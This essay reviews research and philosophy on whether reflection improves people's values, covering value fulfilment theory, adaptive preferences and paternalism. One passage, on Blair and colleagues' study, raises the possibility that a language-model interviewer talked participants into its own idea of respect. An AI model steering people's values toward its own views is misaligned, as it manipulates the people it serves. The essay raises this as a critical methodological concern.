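Maria and Bob are invented, and what they learn was chosen to fit the example. Psychologists have asked real people to think about their values and preferences, then measured what happened. The results give only mixed support to the idea that reflection helps.

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values are often cultural truisms, beliefs that people widely share and rarely question. Most of us agree that honesty matters, for example, and seldom have to defend the claim. If so, people should have few reasons ready for their values, and asking for reasons should unsettle those values. In the first of three experiments, participants who analysed their reasons for particular values changed their ratings of those values. In the second, this happened only when the experimenters had not given them supporting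 reasons.

These experiments suggest that many people have little justification for their values. But people may have reasons that they can't produce at short notice. Maria might take a week to remember that a stranger once sat with her mother. The second experiment also suggests that someone else can easily make a person's values more stable. A list of arguments from an experimenter might protect a bad value just as well as a good one.

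The third experiment found the same effect across people with a range of traits. However, some participants' new ratings predicted their related attitudes less well than their old ratings had. This was true only of high self-monitors, people who readily adjust how they present themselves to suit the company. Perhaps they gave reasons that sounded good and then rated the values to match.

These findings don't show whether the new ratings were better. Suppose a student rates equality highly, tries to explain why, and then rates it a little lower. She may have discovered that she cares about it less than she thought, or she may only have failed to put into words what she cares about. A study can show that reflection changes people's values, makes them more stable or leaves people more satisfied. Judging whether any of these is an improvement also requires a standard, and the same result can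 be good by one standard and bad by another.

### Choosing a poster

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) studied preferences rather than values, but also checked whether people were still happy with their choices weeks later. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster in private to take home.

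Of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took a Monet or Van Gogh poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. An experimenter telephoned an average of about three and a half weeks later and reached 40 of the women. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a standardised score combining their answers, the women who had analysed their reasons averaged −0.26 and the others +0.26.

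Wilson and colleagues explain this by noting that it is easier to say why a cat on a rope is funny than why a painting of water lilies is beautiful. The women seem to have adopted whatever attitude their reasons implied, then returned to their usual way of judging posters once those reasons had faded. If that is right, reflection gave them a temporary preference that didn't suit them.

This explanation fits poorly with the scores of women who gave reasons but still took a painting. They should have had nothing to regret, yet they averaged −0.10, against +0.23 for women who took a painting without giving reasons. Wilson and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons, because the women's own choices determined their groups and some groups were tiny. Still, giving reasons may make people less satisfied with a choice even when it doesn't change what they choose.

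The loss of satisfaction was also concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, although the evidence for this difference was weaker. Giving reasons may do less harm to people who know the subject well, but Maio and Olson's results suggest that many of us have little practice at explaining even the values we have held all our lives.

In an earlier and more famous experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The correlation between their ratings and those of trained tasters was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had. Ben Newell and David Shanks object, in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, that most students tasted all the jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the jams. In an initial version, five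 students explained their reactions after each jam and agreed more closely with the trained tasters, though five is too few to prove anything.

Wilson and colleagues recognise a more basic problem with the jam experiment. If a student and the experts prefer different jams, it is hard to see what is wrong with her preference. The poster study measured people's satisfaction several weeks later, which is closer to their own standard. But this measure isn't neutral either, because someone who decides after careful thought to look after a difficult relative may be less satisfied three weeks later and still think she chose well.

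Later research gives little support to a general warning against thinking. Newell and Shanks describe repeated failures to replicate a related finding, that people make better complex choices after being distracted. In a study with almost 400 participants, distraction gave no advantage. These results undermine the advice to leave decisions to the unconscious, but they don't show what happens when people list their reasons.

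*Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering* (Giblin, Morewedge and Norton, 2013) compared three ways of selecting a poster in a study of 133 students. Some thought carefully about which of five posters they preferred, some let their minds wander until one came to mind, and others received a poster at random. On a seven-point scale of liking, the careful thinkers rated their posters an average of 5.69, the mind wanderers 5.67, and those given no choice 4.01. A separate group of 101 people had predicted that careful thought would have a clear advantage.

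This study does not directly replicate Wilson's, because nobody listed reasons and the students rated their posters straight away, but it does suggest that careful thought is not harmful in itself. Wilson and colleagues had made a similar point: paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes in the same way. They also thought that examining one's reasons could help with unwelcome reactions such as racial prejudice. Their results are therefore compatible with Tiberius's advice to think about one's values when no decision is pending.

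### Thinking about oneself, death and smoking

In some experiments, reflection seems to have helped people know themselves. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that when people had a chance to think about themselves, their self-ratings were closer to their friends' ratings of them. This is relevant to emotional suitability, because a person who falls asleep over the classics has to notice that he does. How much reflection helped depended on its type and length.

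Hixon and Swann also counted it as insight when people chose to interact with someone who saw them as they saw themselves, rather than with someone who flattered them. This is weaker evidence, since people may have chosen someone who shared their mistakes about themselves. Agreement with how their friends see them is better evidence, although friends can make the same mistakes.

In two studies by Prentice, Kasser and Sheldon (2018), participants wrote for six days about either their own death or dental pain, and reported their values up to 12 days later. Participants who wrote about death and were very open to new experience moved towards intrinsic values, such as close relationships and personal growth, and away from extrinsic ones, such as money and popularity.

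Many readers will think this was an improvement, and self-determination theory supports that view, but only with a claim about what is good for people in general. To show that a particular participant's values had improved by her own standards, researchers would have to find out whether the new values suited her, whether she had reasons for them, and whether they lasted beyond 12 days. After a week of thinking about death, she might have learned what she cares about, or she might just be sad and want company.

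A thesis by Van Berkel raises the same difficulty. Participants who evaluated values superficially rated hierarchy as more important, but their ratings of equality did not change. In another of the studies, depleting participants' capacity for mental effort produced no significant difference from a control group. An egalitarian might take the first result to show that careful thought improves people's values, but would probably not have concluded that hierarchy is better if careful thought had made people favour it. The egalitarian would then be judging values by whether they favour equality, rather than by how much thought people gave them.

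A change in people's values is easier to defend as an improvement when it makes them more willing to accept the truth, because people can't test their values against facts they refuse to hear. In *Why Does Writing About Important Values Reduce Defensiveness?*, smokers who wrote about a value important to them became more willing to accept information that smoking harms health. Feelings of love and connection accounted for the effect. However, the smokers were affirming a value, not questioning it, so the exercise might have made them better at examining their other values while protecting that one.

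### How long values last

Experiments that last a few weeks reveal little about how stable people's values are. Longitudinal studies, which measure the same people's values more than once, are more useful. Most of them use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten broad values. In *Values and Subjective Well-Being*, Schwartz and Sortheix (2018) describe how these values form a circle, in which neighbours such as tradition and conformity are compatible, and opposites such as stimulation and security conflict. Research in more than 80 countries largely supports this arrangement.

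Four longitudinal studies in different countries and languages suggest that people's values can change in a systematic way. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values also became slightly more important and conflicting ones slightly less. People who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and once the researchers accounted for these events, age made only a marginal difference.

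A person's values may have lasted because little has happened to test them. A woman of fifty who has always lived in one town and done one job may have very stable values, but they have been tested less than those of a thirty-year-old who has emigrated, divorced and changed careers. When people's values change after such events, the studies don't show how much of the change came from reflecting on the events and how much from the events alone.

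Schwartz's circle arranges kinds of motivation, so its orderly pattern doesn't show that a person's values are coherent. Maria's concern for her patients and her love for her son both belong under what Schwartz calls benevolence, the wish to help people one is in frequent contact with, yet she can't spend the same evening with both her patients and her son.

### Nine days of diaries

Psychologists have also found that which values people hold is only weakly related to how happy they are. Schwartz and Sortheix report an analysis of more than 120,000 people in 35 countries in which none of the ten values measured correlated with life satisfaction more strongly than 0.11. Fulfilling one's values might matter more than which values they are, as value fulfilment theory would suggest. People who feel they are living by their values do tend to report higher well-being, but this could be because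 feeling well makes it easier to live by them.

In *Value fulfillment and well-being*, Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of fulfilling values on well-being from the reverse effect. They recruited 184 people from Europe, India and Türkiye, with an average age of 27, and collected 1,434 daily diary reports over nine days. Each evening, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they had acted in line with five of Schwartz's values, and answered questions about their mood, satisfaction, motivation, sleep, stress, anxiety and depression. Hanel and colleagues then tested whether fulfilling a value on one day predicted well-being on the next, and whether well-being predicted fulfilment.

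The table gives estimates for positive well-being, which combined mood, satisfaction, motivation and sleep. An asterisk marks statistically significant results (*p* < 0.01).

| Value | Fulfilment predicting next-day well-being | Well-being predicting next-day fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.11* | 0.07 |
| Conformity | 0.06* | 0.03 |
| Hedonism | 0.05* | 0.06 |
| Achievement | 0.05 | 0.17* |
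| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.12* |

Fulfilling one's values and well-being therefore seem to influence each other, but the direction differs by value. People who had acted independently felt slightly better the next day, and people who felt good were more likely to achieve something or seek out novelty the next day. Fulfilling hedonism also predicted slightly less stress, anxiety and depression. According to the abstract, positive well-being also predicted more fulfilment of self-direction, and negative well-being predicted less fulfilment of achievement, but neither estimate passed the threshold. An earlier diary study, which asked about living by one's values in general, found that well-being affected fulfilment but found no effect in the other direction.

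Hanel and colleagues expected fulfilling a value to lift people's mood more if they considered that value important, but they found no sign of this. This makes it harder to treat good moods as evidence that people are fulfilling their own values. If acting in line with conformity lifts mood as much in people who care little about conformity as in people who care a great deal, the benefit may come from the activity rather than from their valuing it.

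A defender can reply that the categories are too broad. Two people might both rate achievement highly, though one wants to win chess tournaments and the other wants to run a bakery, and neither may think a good day at the office fulfils what they value. DeYoung and Tiberius have suggested measuring the specific values that matter to each person instead. The sample of 184 may also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

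The diaries can't confirm or refute value fulfilment theory as an account of what well-being is, because they recorded how people felt, and the theory doesn't define well-being as feeling good. A father who sits up all night with a sick child may fulfil one of his deepest values and feel terrible the next day.

### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked participants whether a change in someone's values was an improvement, which none of the studies above did. They wanted to find values that could guide how AI systems respond to people, and tried their method on a representative sample of 500 Americans.

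Each participant chose one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent wants a ten-year-old to stop playing on the computer and do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then interviewed the participant about how to respond. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 might ask what good the slogan protects, or about a time when they had lived by it. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which listed what the person would pay attention to when making such a choice.

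GPT-4 also wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define this, roughly, as follows:

Value *A* is wiser than value *B* in a context if someone who has learned to choose by *A* no longer needs *B* there. For example, *A* may clarify what was really important about *B*, or balance *B* with other important values.

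For instance, a parent might start by valuing obedience and come to value her son's ability to manage his own work. If she now thinks she wanted obedience for the sake of that ability, she has gained wisdom in this sense. The definition is close to the standards of justification and coherence, and it doesn't specify which values are wise.

Whenever a majority agreed that moving from one value to another was a gain, Klingefjord and colleagues linked the two. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small circle of judgements that led back to its starting point. About 89% of participants thought their own value had been placed fairly, and about 70% had learned something about other people's values.

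In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as more participants' judgements came in, although nobody had told the other participants to defer to people with experience. This fits Tiberius's view that some reasons for valuing a thing are available only to people who have tried it, but the evidence is limited to one value in one case.

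These early results suggest that people who disagree about abortion can often recognise the same change as a kind of learning. The lack of circles is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 100 links among 85 values leave few chances for a circle to form.

It is harder to say what the agreement shows about the values themselves. Participants were judging fictional people, so their answers don't show whether the value they judged wiser would suit them or whether they would keep it for long. A majority can also share a prejudice. In many times and places, most people would have said that a woman grew wiser when she gave up her ambitions for her husband's career, and a storyteller could easily have made this sound like learning what really mattered.

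The storytelling is the most serious problem. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story may have swayed participants. A good test would be to write an equally skilful story about someone whose values change in the opposite direction. If readers also think the parent who learns to value obedience has grown wiser, they are responding to the story rather than to the values.

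When Klingefjord and colleagues published the study, they were training a model on a larger moral graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer to use it. They also hoped to replace the invented stories with accounts of how people's values had changed in real conversations.

### When the questions shape the answers

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether a reflective conversation helps a computer predict an individual's judgements. In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent pick apples among other agents' orchards and explained when it was behaving respectfully. A language model suggested what each person's judgements seemed to be based on, proposed other features they might consider, and asked for their reaction. In the second study, nine people said what a self-driving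 car should do when every option might harm someone.

Participants then labelled 50 new situations. For some of these, Blair and colleagues compared the system's predictions with those of a similar system that had not prompted reflection. Accuracy was 68% with reflection and 59% without it in the first study, and 65% and 53% in the second. The second improvement is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points. But in the second study, a simple network trained on 30 of a person's labels, with no conversation, reached 79%.

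These figures measure how well the system understood people, not whether people's judgements improved. In the second study, only one of the nine revised their account after seeing the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when they are already fixed.

In the first study, though, the system's suggestions led five people to reconsider what they meant by respect. This may have been a welcome reinterpretation of a value, like Jane's when she finds another outlet for her creativity, or the system may have talked them into its own idea of respect. We can't tell which from the accuracy figures, because participants labelled the situations after the conversation. If the system had talked someone into its own idea, it would also have predicted her labels more accurately.

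An interviewer can have this effect without arguing for anything, through the choice of example. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), people thought about equality and then divided points between groups. Those who had considered a typical example of equality shared the points more equally than those who had considered an unusual one or had only been reminded of the value.

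An interviewer has to use some example, but she can repeat the conversation with a different one or have a colleague who expects the opposite answer ask the questions. If a participant's account of respect changes each time, the interviewer has learned more about how the questions affect the answers than about what the participant values.

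## Whether values can be improved without imposing the theorist's own

An interviewer who keeps her opinions to herself can still steer someone's thinking about his values by choosing which examples he considers. Philosophers who say what would improve a person's values may similarly build their own view of what is worth valuing into their standards for improvement.

In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, Shogenji (2025) says that neither main kind of theory has solved this problem. Objectivists can tell people which of their values are defective, but their lists of good things look arbitrary, because they disagree about what belongs on the list and each list seems to reflect its author's upbringing. Shogenji expects that a Zen monk's list would be very different, with a strong emphasis on non-attachment. Subjectivists don't use lists, but they seem able to offer only instrumental guidance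 about how a person can get more of what she already values. They could tell someone who cares only about indolence how to be idle more efficiently, but not whether to care about anything else.

Tiberius presents value fulfilment theory as a middle path. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she argues that well-being is an ideal rooted in a person's psychology, so the person's values may need to change, but the ideal doesn't impose external values on them.

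1. Valuing, by its nature, is open to standards of emotional suitability, justification, stability and coherence.
2. These standards are formal. They concern how a person holds her values, whereas substantive standards concern what she values.
3. They are enough to identify the errors in people's values that we want to identify.
4. So it is possible to improve a person's values by her own lights, without relying on the theorist's values.

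The first two premises support a modest version of the conclusion, that *some* improvements don't depend on the theorist's values. The more ambitious version requires the third. Without it, a defender could explain why the woman with anorexia should stop valuing thinness, but might be unable to explain why someone whose bad values fit together well should change them.

### Does valuing supply the standards?

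If the four standards belong to valuing as truth belongs to belief, then valuing something without caring about those standards should be as hard as believing something without caring whether it is true.

Justification comes closest to passing this test, since a man who happily admits that he can say nothing in favour of what he is devoted to sounds like someone with a compulsion. Stability passes in part, because valuing is a lasting pattern, but an attitude can last for years without surviving much reflection. Coherence does worse, because a woman can love sailing, know that it keeps her from a garden she also values, and not mind neglecting the garden. The conflict gives her a reason to change something only if she wants to do well by both.

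In *The Reflective Life*, Tiberius starts instead from what a reflective person already values. According to a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she claims that anyone who endorses values on reflection is already committed to two more, life-satisfaction and self-direction. Someone who wants her life to bear her own scrutiny must want her commitments to suit her feelings, so that she finds them rewarding to pursue. Self-direction is, roughly, living by values she accepts for herself. Tiberius argues that these two commitments imply a demand for coherence.

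The reviewer accepts the strategy but says Tiberius never makes clear what life-satisfaction is. Tiberius describes it as part thought and part feeling, but explains it largely through a five-item questionnaire, the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which is almost entirely about what people think. One item, quoted by the University of Kansas, reads "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life." The ascetic monk who longs for company could agree with that year after year without ever enjoying his life. If life-satisfaction is only a judgement, it doesn't show that his values should suit his feelings, and if it includes enjoyment, he can deny that he was ever committed to it.

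Other people may reject these commitments too. A man who values spontaneity might think that asking whether one's life can bear scrutiny spoils it. Yet he still holds his life to a standard if he turned down a permanent job to keep his weeks free, is proud of that decision, and would be dismayed to find that he had spent ten years doing whatever his louder friends suggested. If he instead followed every impulse, with no lasting attachment even to spontaneity, he would have no values in Tiberius's sense and so none to improve.

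A nun who values obedience is harder to accommodate. She wants her superior's judgement to govern her life, and she thinks it is a fault even to wonder whether to obey. A defender may reply that she directs herself by choosing to obey. This may be true of a woman who entered the convent at thirty after long thought, but it is much less true of one whose parents left her there at six. If "self-direction" covers both women, it excludes very little. Still, even the second woman obeys because she believes God speaks through her superior. If she found out that the superior had been inventing the orders to enrich a nephew, she would, by her own standard, no longer have that reason to obey. So the standard of justification applies to her whether or not she cares about self-direction.

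Suppose a novelist values inner conflict. He half believes in God and thinks that being torn keeps his work honest. If Raibley and Tiberius think that valuing things without inner conflict is good for him whatever he thinks of it, they have added an ideal of their own. If their view is only that he, like the ascetic monk, gains less from something he only partly values, he can accept that and still have no reason to want his conflict to end.

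*The Reflective Life* also recommends qualities with more obvious content. In *Books & Papers*, Tiberius lists cautious optimism about human nature as part of wisdom. The reviewer explains that Tiberius defends such virtues on the grounds that they help make a person's values coherent. But a man who has seen a great deal of cruelty may value his solitude, his dogs and his low expectations of other people, and it isn't obvious that optimism would make these values more coherent.

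The first premise therefore needs a qualification. The four standards apply to people who have values and want them to guide their lives. That includes the nun, the novelist and almost everyone else. The standards don't require everyone to be self-directed or wholehearted. A theorist who recommends those qualities to everyone is recommending that people be a particular kind of person, and needs a further reason to do so.

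### When the standards disagree

Each standard looks formal on its own, since a gambler's values and a missionary's could both meet it. But two standards can favour opposite choices for the same person. Suppose Joe, the gay evangelical Christian, has no accepting church within reach, so he must either stay in his church and give up romance, or leave. He has accepted the reasons for staying all his life, but staying suits his feelings badly. The table shows invented scores out of ten for each choice.

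| | Suitability | Justification | Stability | Coherence | Total, equal weights | Total, justification doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe stays | 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 22 | 31 |
| Joe leaves | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 25 | 30 |

He should leave if the weights are equal, but stay if justification counts double. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because counting feelings and reasons equally reflects a view about how to live that a Stoic would reject.

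If Joe sets the weights himself, he may say that reasons should count for more, because his church taught him to distrust his feelings. The church's teaching would then affect the result twice, by supplying his reasons and by determining how much they count. If a friend corrects for this by choosing different weights, the result would depend on the friend's weights instead of Joe's.

Tiberius could answer that the standards don't need separate weights, because they all serve a single aim, a life with as much value fulfilment as possible over time. But applying this aim still requires weighing. According to another reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the 2018 book describes Dahlia, who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she values. Tiberius thinks she sacrifices some of her well-being, because she gives up long-term fulfilment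 for what she values most at the moment, but the reviewer is unsure. Tiberius also says that a long-term view doesn't mean preferring whatever lasts longest, and Dahlia may be right that she couldn't live with herself if she did less. Dahlia and Tiberius may disagree about how much weight her present priority should have against thirty years of friendships and holidays.

In *Value Commitments and the Balanced Life* (2005), Tiberius looks to a person with the virtue of balance, and argues that whether moral reasons override this person's other reasons depends on the type of commitment involved. That seems sensible, but a devout person and a secular one are likely to picture a balanced life differently, and the four standards give us no way to choose between their pictures.

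A more cautious defence avoids weights. It counts a change in someone's values as an improvement only if the change does better by at least one standard and worse by none. This rule really is formal, and it leaves Joe's choice open, which many people will think is the right result. But it leaves too much else open. Even the woman with anorexia might lose some stability if she stopped valuing thinness after many years, so the rule might not count that change as an improvement. A defender can answer that duration alone doesn't count, and that valuing thinness probably wouldn't survive honest reflection for long, but we then have to say what honest reflection involves.

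The theorist's values can also affect which improvement a person hears about. In another chapter, *Well-Being, Values and Improving Lives* (2015), Tiberius considers how people's values might change in ways that benefit both them and the planet. Suppose a retired man values adventure but finds long flights exhausting. By his own standards, he might do equally well to take up hill walking near home or join a flying club. An adviser who worries about the climate will mention the hills. She isn't deceiving him or asking him to accept a value he rejects, and he may be grateful, but she chose the hills over the flying club because of her own values.

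### The man who counts blades of grass

The well-known example of the happy grass-counter comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls concluded that this man's good really is a plan of life centred on counting grass.

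The four standards give little reason to disagree. Counting suits the grass-counter's feelings, and he can explain why he does it by pointing to the regularities he has noticed and the satisfaction of an exact total. He has done it for thirty years, and it interferes with nothing else he values. As the reviewer of Tiberius's 2018 book notes, the theory allows us to criticise a person for neglecting things he needs to fulfil his values, such as his health, so we can tell the grass-counter to look after his knees. The reviewer finds it hard to believe that nothing else is wrong, or that such a life could go well for him.

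Defenders of idealised-preference accounts have a good reply to the suspicion that Rawls's grass-counter must be unhappy underneath. Rawls expected us to look first for other explanations of the man's counting, such as an aversion to human company acquired early in life. If we found one, we could criticise his values without imposing our own. He is a counterexample only if every such explanation fails, and we have probably never met anyone like that. Our unease about him may come from the real people he reminds us of.

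Shogenji goes further and gives intuitive judgements about imaginary cases no role in deciding between theories of well-being. Ideas of a good life differ greatly around the world, and Shogenji doubts that anybody's intuitions give special access to the truth. This doubt has some merit, since people who pity the grass-counter may admire a monk who rakes the same gravel every morning, and it isn't easy to say what makes the monk's life better for him. An objectivist might point to the tradition and discipline behind the raking, but a subjectivist will ask why tradition makes raking good for the monk if it doesn't matter to him.

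If the grass-counter isn't making an error, his case doesn't count against the claim that the standards identify the errors we want to identify. But many people did want to say he was making one, so the defender has partly saved the argument by lowering what we expect of it.

### The contented slave

The reviewer's other example, a slave who is content because he has adapted to oppression, is more troubling. He might have been born into slavery, take pride in running his master's household, and want no other life.

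Tiberius can criticise the values of most people in a position like the devoted slave's without saying that freedom is good for everyone. The slave may believe that his master is fond of him, or that people like him are unfit to govern themselves. Since these beliefs are false and his devotion depends on them, it fails by his own standard, like the donor's devotion to the fraudulent charity. His devotion may also conflict with his love for his children, whom the master can sell. Slavery has usually depended on both lies and the power to break up families, so these criticisms apply to much of actual slavery.

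But we can imagine a case they don't cover. Suppose the man has no family, his master treats him kindly, and he knows that only an accident of birth separates the two. According to value fulfilment theory, his life could go well for him, and the reviewer reports that Tiberius concedes this.

Other subjectivist theories have the same difficulty. Shogenji proposes *concurrent dual subjectivism*, which is roughly this:

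A person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is then aware of match those she then values.

This formula doesn't depend on what she would want if she were fully informed, and Shogenji argues that it can still give objective guidance about which values to have. But the contented slave is aware of his conditions and values them. The match is close, so by the formula alone his life is going well. If a second slave hates his position, then under the formula changing his values would be the same kind of gain as releasing him. This recalls the objection that, on such theories, people could do better just by shedding values.

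The subjectivist's best answer is to separate what is good for a person from what others owe him. Owning a person is a grave wrong even if he is content, so an abolitionist never has to prove that slaves are miserable. But most of us also think that slavery is bad *for* a contented slave. We feel sorry for him as well as angry with his owner, and this answer implies that we have no reason to feel sorry for him.

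### Adapting to what one can have

A preference is adaptive if a person has it because her options are limited. Jon Elster named his 1983 book, *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox's change of heart, which the fox doesn't notice, with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

Rejecting every adapted preference would be a mistake. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* highlights coping strategies and adaptation that other people support. A man who loses his sight may learn, with his friends' help, to care more about music and less about painting, and he seems wise to do so. Raibley told the University of Kansas that people should choose values that make sense given their resources, background and cultural environment. This is good advice for someone choosing a career, but the contented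 slave who followed it would stay as he is.

Elster's contrast doesn't separate the good adaptations from the bad ones. Epictetus, who was born into slavery, taught that people should want only what is in their own power. A slave who deliberately trained himself to do this might be adapting sensibly, but his situation would be no less terrible. Asking whether the value would last if the person had more options doesn't help either. The blind man might go back to painting if he recovered his sight, but this wouldn't show that he had been wrong to turn to music.

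The obvious difference between them is that the slave adapted to an injustice. A theorist could therefore give less authority to values that injustice produced. This would require a moral judgement about the slave's circumstances but not a list of things he ought to value, so it would depart less from neutrality than an objective list would. But if we discount his pride in the household, we have to say which values count instead, and he may have no others.

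*Adaptive Values and Subjective Ill-Being* (2025), a chapter on this subject by Qiannan Li and Tiberius, has "values" in its title, whereas most philosophers write about preferences. Someone who prefers housework only because no employer will hire her may lose that preference the day she gets an offer. But someone who *values* keeping house has built her life around it, so it is less plausible that her attitude is superficial, and she has more to lose by giving it up.

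The title's other topic is ill-being, or what is bad for a person. A subjectivist can't easily show that a thoroughly adapted person is badly off, since she has no frustrated values. The subjectivist has to find something else of hers that her circumstances frustrate. She may be exhausted and dislike it, or she may have wanted to be a nurse before she learned not to hope for it. Without something of this kind, a subjectivist has no grounds for saying that her life goes badly.

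### Are substantive standards a defect?

The defender of neutrality therefore faces a dilemma. She can accept that the grass-counter and the contented slave may be living well, but then the standards miss errors that many people want to identify. Or she can add a standard on which these lives are bad, such as that subjection to another person's will is bad for anybody, and give up the claim that the standards are all formal.

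Someone who takes the first course can say that the alternative is worse. Suppose the contented slave is told that freedom would be good for him even if he never came to care about it. By Railton's resonance requirement, this is an alienated conception of his good. The slave may also ask why freedom is on the objectivists' list when non-attachment isn't, and Shogenji doubts that they have an answer that doesn't depend on where they grew up.

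Objectivists can reply that substantive standards are fine as long as they are true. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking causes cancer isn't imposing her opinion, even though it is her opinion. An objectivist who says that servitude is bad for people takes herself to be reporting a fact in the same way. She may be mistaken, and claims about well-being are harder to check than claims about cancer. But disagreement between cultures doesn't show that no one is right, just as disagreement about the shape of the earth didn't.

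She can also point out that subjectivism isn't neutral either, because it makes the controversial claim that only a person's attitudes make things good for them. Many religious people think that closeness to God is good for them whether or not they care about it, and that the worst thing that could happen to them would be to stop caring. A subjectivist has to say they are wrong about what makes something good for them.

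Bringing up children poses another difficulty for neutrality. Tiberius argues against the simple desire theory that parents try to give their children the right desires, and it is unclear where the standard of rightness would come from. She can say that parents should encourage values their child is likely to be able to fulfil throughout her life. But grass-counting would do well on that test, since it costs little and grass is easy to find. Parents who would be sorry to see their daughter take it up probably have some further idea of what a good life contains.

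Hybrid theories, an apparent compromise, count something as good for a person only if it is worthwhile and he cares about it. Oddly, this implies that neither service nor freedom does the slave any good unless he changes, since his service isn't worthwhile and he doesn't care about freedom. Shogenji objects that such theories also inherit the problem of arbitrariness, since the theorist must still decide which things are worthwhile.

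The objectivist has the stronger argument that substantive standards are not in themselves a defect. But she still has to explain to the slave why freedom is good for *him*, and repeating that it is good for people won't satisfy him. The subjectivist has to explain to the rest of us why we pity him. Neither explanation is needed in the many cases where a person's own concerns already show that something is wrong. The woman with anorexia, for example, has reason to change whether or not health belongs on an objective list.

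### Overriding a friend's values

Even if a theorist could say exactly how someone's values should improve, it wouldn't follow that anyone should try to improve them. An objectivist can think that a friend is wasting his life counting blades of grass and also that it is none of her business. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius gives four conditions for when it makes sense for a helper to discount, ignore or override what a person now values.

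1. The person's values are truly harmful to her.
2. She could change.
3. The helper has the right kind of relationship with her.
4. The helper knows enough about all of this.

The requirement of real harm is strict because interference has drawbacks of its own. If a friend criticises every man a woman goes out with, the woman will soon stop confiding in her and won't turn to her when things go badly. People also usually get some pleasure and satisfaction from succeeding by the standards of a poor value. Tiberius's clearest case for stepping in is a woman who endangers herself and her children by staying with an abusive partner. Other cases are addiction and membership of a cult, where a person's values may threaten her life.

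If the person can't change, criticising her values may only make her unhappy. If she can, much depends on the critic. Tiberius considers trust, intimacy, skill in saying difficult things, and how far the two people's lives are intertwined. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else does, but neither can assume that the other means well. Parents may care about their grown-up daughter's welfare more than anything, but still see her as the child she was. A therapist can help with less intimacy because she knows more about people in general. The more intrusive the help, the more strictly these conditions apply, so a friend who could reasonably offer advice may not be justified in using force.

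Helpers can never be certain that they know enough. Tiberius suggests that they learn more about the person, proceed cautiously, and begin with what almost everyone values, such as health, friendship and comfort. This is usually safe, since illness, pain and poverty are bad for people with very different values. But a helper's idea of what almost everyone values can easily include her own values. For example, a woman who likes living alone may have friends who are sure that she, like everyone, must want a partner.

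Another problem is that the helper may be the one who judges whether he meets the conditions. A controlling husband may sincerely believe that he is close to his wife, that she trusts him, and that her wish to go back to work is harming her. On Tiberius's account, sharing his life with her can make it more acceptable for him to criticise her values, but it also means that he gains if she stays at home. Tiberius says that mutual dependence is not enough without the other qualities. A helper who would benefit from the change he recommends should probably ask someone who wouldn't benefit whether he is right.

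The conditions give sensible results in the two difficult cases. The grass-counter's value does him no serious harm, so his friends should leave him alone. In the case of the contented slave, his owner and whoever enforces the owner's claim need to change first. They can free him without overriding his values, since he may go on running the household for wages if he likes.

### What a government may assume

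Governments have far more power than friends and know individual citizens far less well. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Haybron and Tiberius argue that widely accepted principles of respect for persons forbid a government to assume *any* view of well-being, including subjectivism, when it makes policies meant to make people better off. It should instead promote what those people see as good for them, which might be pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian.

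They call this position pragmatic subjectivism. It is a view about how governments should act, so an objectivist about well-being can accept it. She may believe that knowledge is good for everyone but deny that a minister has any right to act on that belief. A religious citizen who thinks his good lies in closeness to God can keep that view too, because the policy counts closeness to God as his good.

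Haybron and Tiberius want governments to promote citizens' "personal welfare values", the values that people see as bearing on their own well-being, rather than simply satisfy their preferences. A man may prefer cake to fruit and still value his health, so a health campaign could serve him by his own standards. It would do little for someone who knows the risks and doesn't think a longer life would be better for her. The proposal therefore differs from policies on which officials assume that everyone would choose the fruit if they were thinking clearly.

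The proposal still depends on a moral value, respect for persons, that some people reject. It is neutral about what makes a life go well and doesn't need to be neutral about everything.

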